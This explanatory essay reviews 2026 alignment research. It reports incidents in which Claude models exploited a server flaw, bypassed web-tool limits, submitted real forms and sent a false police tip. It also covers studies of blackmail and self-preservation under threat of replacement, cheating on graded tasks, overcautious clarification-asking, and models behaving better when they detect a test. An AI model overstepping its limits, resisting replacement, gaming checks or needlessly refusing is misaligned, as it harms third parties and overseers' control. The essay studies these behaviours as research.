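Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes failures that nobody had staged. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates the harm as minimal.

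Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives more detail on three incidents. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's analysis tool and used a flaw in the server to finish its calculation. While carrying out example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

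These situations were less dramatic than the honeypots. Nobody was about to shut the model down, and in most cases it kept going when it should have stopped. A developer writing examples about blackmail and sabotage could easily forget to cover situations like a form failing to load.

As with Waymo's recalls, the cases alone do not show that training from principles failed, or that it caused them. The models' own accounts don't settle the matter either. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that a model's explanations of its actions are not a reliable guide to its motives.

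According to the same article, Anthropic is also revising its training tasks so that they do not reward models for getting around restrictions. Kutasov and colleagues had already written that they do not expect their methods to prevent cheating if other training encourages it. In a later Anthropic study of such cheating, Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on the most badly designed tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated often on graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary version elsewhere. It misbehaved more widely only when the researchers made a situation look like a graded task. How far good or bad behavior learned in training carries over may therefore depend on which situations the model treats as similar.

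Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built software to detect and block such actions. The software blocked all the reported cases in a test, but those cases had prompted its development, so the test is little evidence that it would block new kinds of failure.

Serious failures may also be too rare for staged tests to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four serious cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. About 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, so the four cases amount to about one for every 2.3 million such transcripts.

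### Looking for missing concepts inside a model

Anthropic found the gap in its safety examples only through a test. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a way to look for gaps in the training data itself.

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The Qwen team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B, the model in this experiment, has about 65,000 features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, which a language model can describe after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

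The team then takes a sample of existing safety examples. A language model rates how relevant each feature's description is to safety. If a feature is relevant but no example in the sample activates it, the training data lacks that concept. Another model writes a request that expresses the concept, along with disguised versions of the request. The correct response is a refusal for harmful requests and a normal answer for harmless ones. Finally, the program checks each new example and keeps it only if it activates the intended feature.

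The team measures coverage as

$$\text{Cov}(D) = \frac{\text{number of target features that at least one example in } D \text{ activates}}{\text{number of target features}},$$

where $D$ is the set of examples. Their method reached 99.74%, while the same number of safety examples written without target features left considerable gaps. The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because the program discards examples that miss their target and a single example is enough to cover a feature. The list of features also comes from what the model learned in pretraining. If the model has no concept of a certain danger, no feature will reveal that it is missing.

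To test whether the fine-tuned model behaves better, the team gave it harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the existing safety examples.

| Safety examples added to general training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
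| 4,000 existing, 4,000 for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples in total, the method almost matched the accuracy achieved with 120,000 existing ones. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average of two error rates, the share of harmful requests that succeed and the share of harmless requests that are refused. The whole gain over 8,000 existing examples comes from fewer refusals of harmless requests, while the success rate of harmful requests rose from 22% to 24%. The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 requests of each kind. If so, the increase is only four requests and could be chance.

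Fewer needless refusals are valuable because training on dangers often makes models overcautious. But the team set out to cover rare kinds of unsafe behaviour, and the results do not show that the model became better at resisting them. A fairer test would use harmful requests about the missing concepts, taken from a source not used in the training.

The same features can also produce examples of bad behaviour. Qwen models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, but too rarely for reinforcement learning to give them much practice in avoiding it. The team found features associated with repetition and strengthened them in one response from each group. Training could then penalise the repetition, and the models stopped repeating themselves faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt to produce better responses in this way had failed. The team concludes that it is easier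 to push a model into a mistake than into a correct chain of reasoning.

Classifiers that detect bad responses also need examples of them, which become scarcer as models improve. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model for a bad response with pushing its activations in a direction associated with, for example, toxic or made-up statements. They replaced the bad responses in a classifier's training data with generated ones. Pushing the activations gave a better classifier for three of four types of bad response, but only 41 of the 136 settings did better than simply asking. A stronger push generally made the responses more alike. For responses that contradicted their source material, a moderate push gave the best classifier, even though a stronger one produced more obvious violations.

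## Synthetic documents about AI conduct, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic lowered Claude's blackmail rate partly by training it on synthetic documents about its constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Other groups have studied such documents more closely. If the documents work, developers could influence what a model does in dangerous situations that nobody has demonstrated or imagined.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Later training uses far fewer examples to turn the model into an assistant. When the assistant faces a situation unlike any of those examples, it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, as Anthropic suspected had happened in the blackmail tests.

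*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of personas. A model predicts text better if it can infer who is speaking, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of speaker. On this view, later training assembles the assistant from these personas, and the assistant inherits their values. Attempts to influence values during pretraining go back at least to 2023, when Tomek Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into it.

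### Thousands of documents for each question

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

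The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is how often the model picks the bad action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about AIs in similar situations for each article question, but none for the textbook questions.

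All the models then went through the same training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows their scores after this training, when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
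| Ordinary, plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus good conduct | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about good conduct helped far more than removing discussion of AI. The benefit lasted through later training and carried over to the textbook questions. But those questions cover much the same dangers in the same two-choice format, so they show only that the model could answer new questions about familiar dangers, not that it would handle a new kind of danger.

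Tice and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may have worked better than others they tried mainly because they resembled the questions. One alternative set, classic stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, did much worse. These stories resembled the questions less, but they also consisted mostly of plot and scenery, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

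The documents also covered a subject that the later training mostly left out. The safety examples in that training mostly dealt with people misusing the model, whereas the questions were about misconduct by the AI itself. OLMo-2 7B, an existing model of similar size, scored 8% under the same instruction without the added documents, so a model can reach a low score without them.

After later training, the model pretrained on documents about bad AI conduct did better than the ordinary model, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily remove behaviour that a model has already learned well. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining finished at 42%.

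### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by Korbak and colleagues in March 2026, reports a test of the same kind of document on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and later fine-tuning, one version of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good conduct, another on 230,000 about bad conduct, and a third on neither. The team then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, partly by reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the documents' effect.

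As expected, the version trained on documents about good AI conduct chose the good action most often on Tice's questions, followed by the version trained without such documents and then the version trained on documents about bad conduct. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions chose the good action much more often than Tice's models had.

On seven chat tests, the versions trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The two document-trained versions differed clearly on only two tests. The one trained on documents about good conduct did better on blackmail, and the one trained on documents about bad conduct did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On the agent tests, which gave the models chances to break rules secretly or cheat at impossible programming tasks, all three versions had about the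 same average score.

Without the control version, which used bad examples, the chat results would have looked like evidence that models imitate the good AIs they read about. Abu-Mostafa had used a similar control in currency trading, where teaching the opposite of the true hint made returns worse. Here the bad examples mostly worked as well as the good ones, so the gain on the chat tests can hardly be explained by how the AIs in the documents behaved. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the cases where bad examples did better.

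### Explaining the reasons before giving the examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use documents for a different purpose, to help a model learn the intended principles from fine-tuning. Many companies fine-tune a model on conversations that follow its constitution, which some call a model spec. A set of conversations can fit several principles, so the model may learn the wrong one. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues therefore train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

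In one experiment, two copies of a small model learned from the same conversations to prefer some cheeses to others, for example cream cheese to Brie. Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

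Li and colleagues then tested whether the method reduces dangerous behaviour. Their spec on self-preservation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation had one question and one answer. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had the chance to leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

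| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. The documents also cut the number of conversations the models needed to reach the same level by a factor of 10 to 60, which is useful when good examples are hard to make. The advantage can disappear when examples are plentiful. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents.

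The situations in these tests were new to the models, but they tested for self-preservation, which the spec addressed directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence about dangers overlooked in the spec.

Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that added the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. A reason may help where a rule's wording does not clearly apply, as is likely in a situation the rule's writers did not foresee.

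### Why the results conflict

| | Documents | Model | Later training | Tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenes matched to the questions | 6.9 billion parameters | Conversations and ranked answers, some about safety | Two-choice questions | Large |
| OpenAI | A subset of the same scenes | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning and no safety training | The same questions, chats and agents | Small on the questions, none on agents |
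| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | 32 billion parameters | Conversations that follow the spec | Agents facing replacement | Large |

Differences between the documents and the tests explain part of the conflict. In OpenAI's study, the effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents, although the model stayed the same. In the tests on image and weather models, learning also carried over only to new cases that resembled the training data in the right way. But Li's email agents also worked in a setting very different from the training conversations, so these differences cannot be the only cause.

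The lack of examples in OpenAI's later training is probably just as important. Li's conversations showed the model how to act on what it had read, while OpenAI's mathematics and programming problems did not. Documents may mainly influence what a model learns from later examples, but they can have some effect without such examples. Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail after only a small general set of chats, and blackmail was also the chat test on which OpenAI's good documents led to better results than the bad ones.

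No study has varied these differences one at a time while holding the others fixed, but experiments published since June 2026 test some of them separately.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Their documents described a charter with rules for sharing the work fairly. They then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter 90% of the time.

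Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments that went to the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation much as before. Only these 164 examples distinguished the two motives, so their influence is less surprising than the 2% suggests. Still, a company's training data could easily contain a few such conflicts without anyone noticing.

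Another of their tests is the closest to the problem of dangers missing from the training examples. This time the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. Some of the documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and the gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with general descriptions. Knowledge of a rule carried over to cases without demonstrations, but not reliably enough for a serious hazard.

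The type of later training also mattered. In a third model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These results support the view that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's negative result. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted after reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that when later training rewards misconduct, character training with synthetic documents at best makes a model learn the misconduct more slowly.

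### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, offer another explanation, based on what a model already associates with a behaviour. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, perhaps because pretraining text links cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this link with about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

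The model seemed convinced, speaking well of cheating and defending this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. A short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misconduct.

Other documents linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already have. After the same reinforcement learning, the model judged more actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. This fits the cheese experiment, since few texts connect cream cheese with a taste for affordable art. It fits Li's agent tests less well, because stories about AIs that resist being shut down are common, yet documents followed by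 examples almost eliminated that behaviour. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and did not combine their documents with examples of good conduct.

### Earlier reading and larger models

Documents may also need to come earlier in training. Minder and colleagues inserted short comments, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments are written in the first person, as the future assistant's reflections on the preceding text. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only in its final stage.

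Models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than ordinary models on moral dilemmas the comments had not targeted. Training on the comments only at the end brought no improvement. With a smaller model and less text, the gain from early training was only about 2 points, so the gain may grow with scale. Tice and colleagues had found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones, but their documents closely matched the test questions. Late training may be enough only for situations similar to those in the documents.

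The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on later examples written in the same voice as the comments. This again suggests that later training must connect the assistant with the text the model was trained on earlier. The models were very small by current standards, and the dilemmas offered only two choices.

Results do not always carry over from one model size to another. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Tice's team and OpenAI used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special context marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the models on risky advice in that context. Outside it, a model with 120 billion parameters that was trained on the documents misbehaved much less than one that was not. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters,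 and an ordinary instruction during training worked at least as well. The successes, like OpenAI's failure with one model and one recipe, may therefore not apply to other models or recipes.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reports mixed results on a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on chats improved scores on all four safety tests. Fine-tuning on documents improved scores on most of them, often adding to the gains from chats. But the team spent many weeks without success, and the documents often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

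The team also found that individually sound examples can teach a model the wrong behavior. It wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and every training chat showed a sensible case of this. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1 + 1?" Anthropic's classifiers needed examples of permitted chemistry for the same reason.

### Would a capable model distrust the documents?

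*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post that its author calls speculative, warns that the method may work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Synthetic documents describe people and events that no other text mentions, so a capable model could recognise them as fabricated. It might conclude that its developers had tried to mislead it about the world because they did not trust it. Pretraining text contains many stories about children who discover such a deception and rebel, and the model might adopt that role. If it learned early to distrust its developers, later training might not undo this. The author prefers documents like Claude's constitution, which sets out principles without inventing facts.

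Commenters answered that developers can avoid deceiving the model by telling it that the stories are synthetic and explaining their purpose. One doubted that this would make the stories less effective. Another argued that a model would probably not understand its own situation while training on the documents, and that by the time it did, the documents would already have given later training a good starting point. The model would also have trained on synthetic text about many other subjects, so it would have little reason to resent these documents in particular.

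*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides some evidence on whether models can learn from documents they recognize as artificial. It examined models that had learned invented facts from synthetic documents. The original Llama model rated documents on many of the subjects as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. The objector replied that this study used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 11 billion in Tice's collection, and that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge of the world were brittle.

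A model can also learn a document's claims and still infer something unwelcome about the people who wrote it. This may have happened with Jose and Stastny's documents. Even before reinforcement learning, they made the model more likely to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, perhaps because it formed a negative view of the documents. Those documents defended cheating, so documents about good conduct might not have this effect.

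OpenAI raises the related measurement problem that documents about AI safety may teach a model to recognise safety tests, and it might then behave better only when it detects a test. One commenter on the distrust objection suggested giving models more real documents that encourage cooperation, although there may not be enough of them.
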